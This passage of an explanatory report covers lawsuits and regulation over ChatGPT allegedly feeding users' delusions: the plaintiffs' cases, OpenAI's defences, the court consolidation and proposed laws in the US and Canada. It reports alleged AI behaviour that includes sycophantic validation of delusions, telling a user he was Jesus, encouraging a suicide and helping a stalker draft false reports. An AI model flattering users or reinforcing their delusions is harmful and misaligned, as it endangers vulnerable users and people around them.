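Other plaintiffs make similar claims but had very different medical histories. Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, describes Jacob Irwin's suit, and Futurism's *Reality Break* covers John Jacquez's. Michael Lines, whose case Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, summarises, has bipolar disorder. The harms in this table are allegations:

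| Plaintiff | Alleged harm | Mental health beforehand, according to the plaintiff's side |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | Delusions about a mathematical discovery, and damage to his reputation | No history of mental illness |
| Jacob Irwin | Mania and delusions, with more than 60 days in hospital | No previous diagnosis |
| John Jacquez | Months of psychosis, repeated hospital stays and financial distress | An existing condition |
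| Michael Lines | Stronger religious delusions and a suicide attempt | Bipolar disorder |

An existing illness does not defeat a claim like Lines's. A defendant is generally responsible for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable, so a company can be liable for making an illness worse. The plaintiff must still show that the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. OpenAI can argue that the illness would have followed the same course anyway, and the medical evidence is often too weak to rule that out.

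People other than users have also sued. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports a suit by the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, according to *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

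### OpenAI's defences and the state of the cases

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, Brooks and the others could lose their strict liability claims and would have to rely mainly on negligence, which requires proof that OpenAI was careless. The plaintiffs reply that features such as flattery and emotional closeness are design choices, like the shape of a car's fuel tank.

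OpenAI has also blamed misuse, as it did in the case of a California boy, Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. That argument would be harder to make against Brooks, who repeatedly asked whether the answers were real. In a case about a university shooting, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a case about a delusional spiral, that defence would depend on what OpenAI could have detected, so Adler's results may matter.

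After a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, a company spokesman said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available (JURIST, *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, 2026). The version's withdrawal may reassure current users, but it does not answer a claim about past harm. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant facts. That is reasonable, since a complaint is one side's account and may quote only the worst parts of a long conversation.

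On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put the twelve cases under common management and paused them until a judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the move, but the plaintiffs in two of the cases opposed it. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. Focal News counted 33 on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco.

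A federal judge has allowed a suit by the estate of the Connecticut woman's son to continue alongside the state cases (Daily Journal, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these people's delusions.

State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They focus on children, but they also allege that the products encourage paranoia and delusions, and they describe sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. These cases could change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT even if individual plaintiffs fail to prove what caused their illnesses.

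### What the law requires in advance

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but a few American states have rules meant to prevent it. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user might be misled. It also lets injured people sue. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar procedure and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a person. These laws would do little for someone with Alary's beliefs, because a man can know he is talking to software and still think it has confirmed his equations.

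Canada had no federal law aimed at this kind of harm when its government began considering the issue in early 2026. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, calls Canada the only G7 country without online harms legislation or a digital safety regulator. Canadians can still sue under ordinary law. In Ontario, a claim over a dangerous product normally requires proof of negligence because Canada's common-law provinces, unlike California, do not apply strict liability to defective products. That may be one reason for a Canadian to sue in California.

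Federal ministers began discussing chatbot rules after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's messages in June 2025. Staff discussed the messages but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and immediate threat. By March 2026, the government was considering whether to include chatbots in the online harms bill it planned to introduce that year and had reconvened an expert panel to advise on this.

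Deciding when a company should report a private conversation is difficult. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor on the panel, wants the bill to cover chatbots but says the government would have to define the threshold for reporting very narrowly. Companies will miss real threats if they report too rarely, but reporting on slight suspicion will send intimate conversations to the police. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has proposed that a judge decide whether anyone may obtain a user's personal information.

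The McGill brief warns against starting with reporting and recommends instead that companies assess the risks of their chatbots, publish their plans for reducing them and answer to an independent regulator. This approach would suit delusions better than a duty to report threats, which would not have helped Alary, since there is no sign that he threatened anyone. Mandatory risk assessments could have made OpenAI test for sycophancy before releasing a model, which it failed to do with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.
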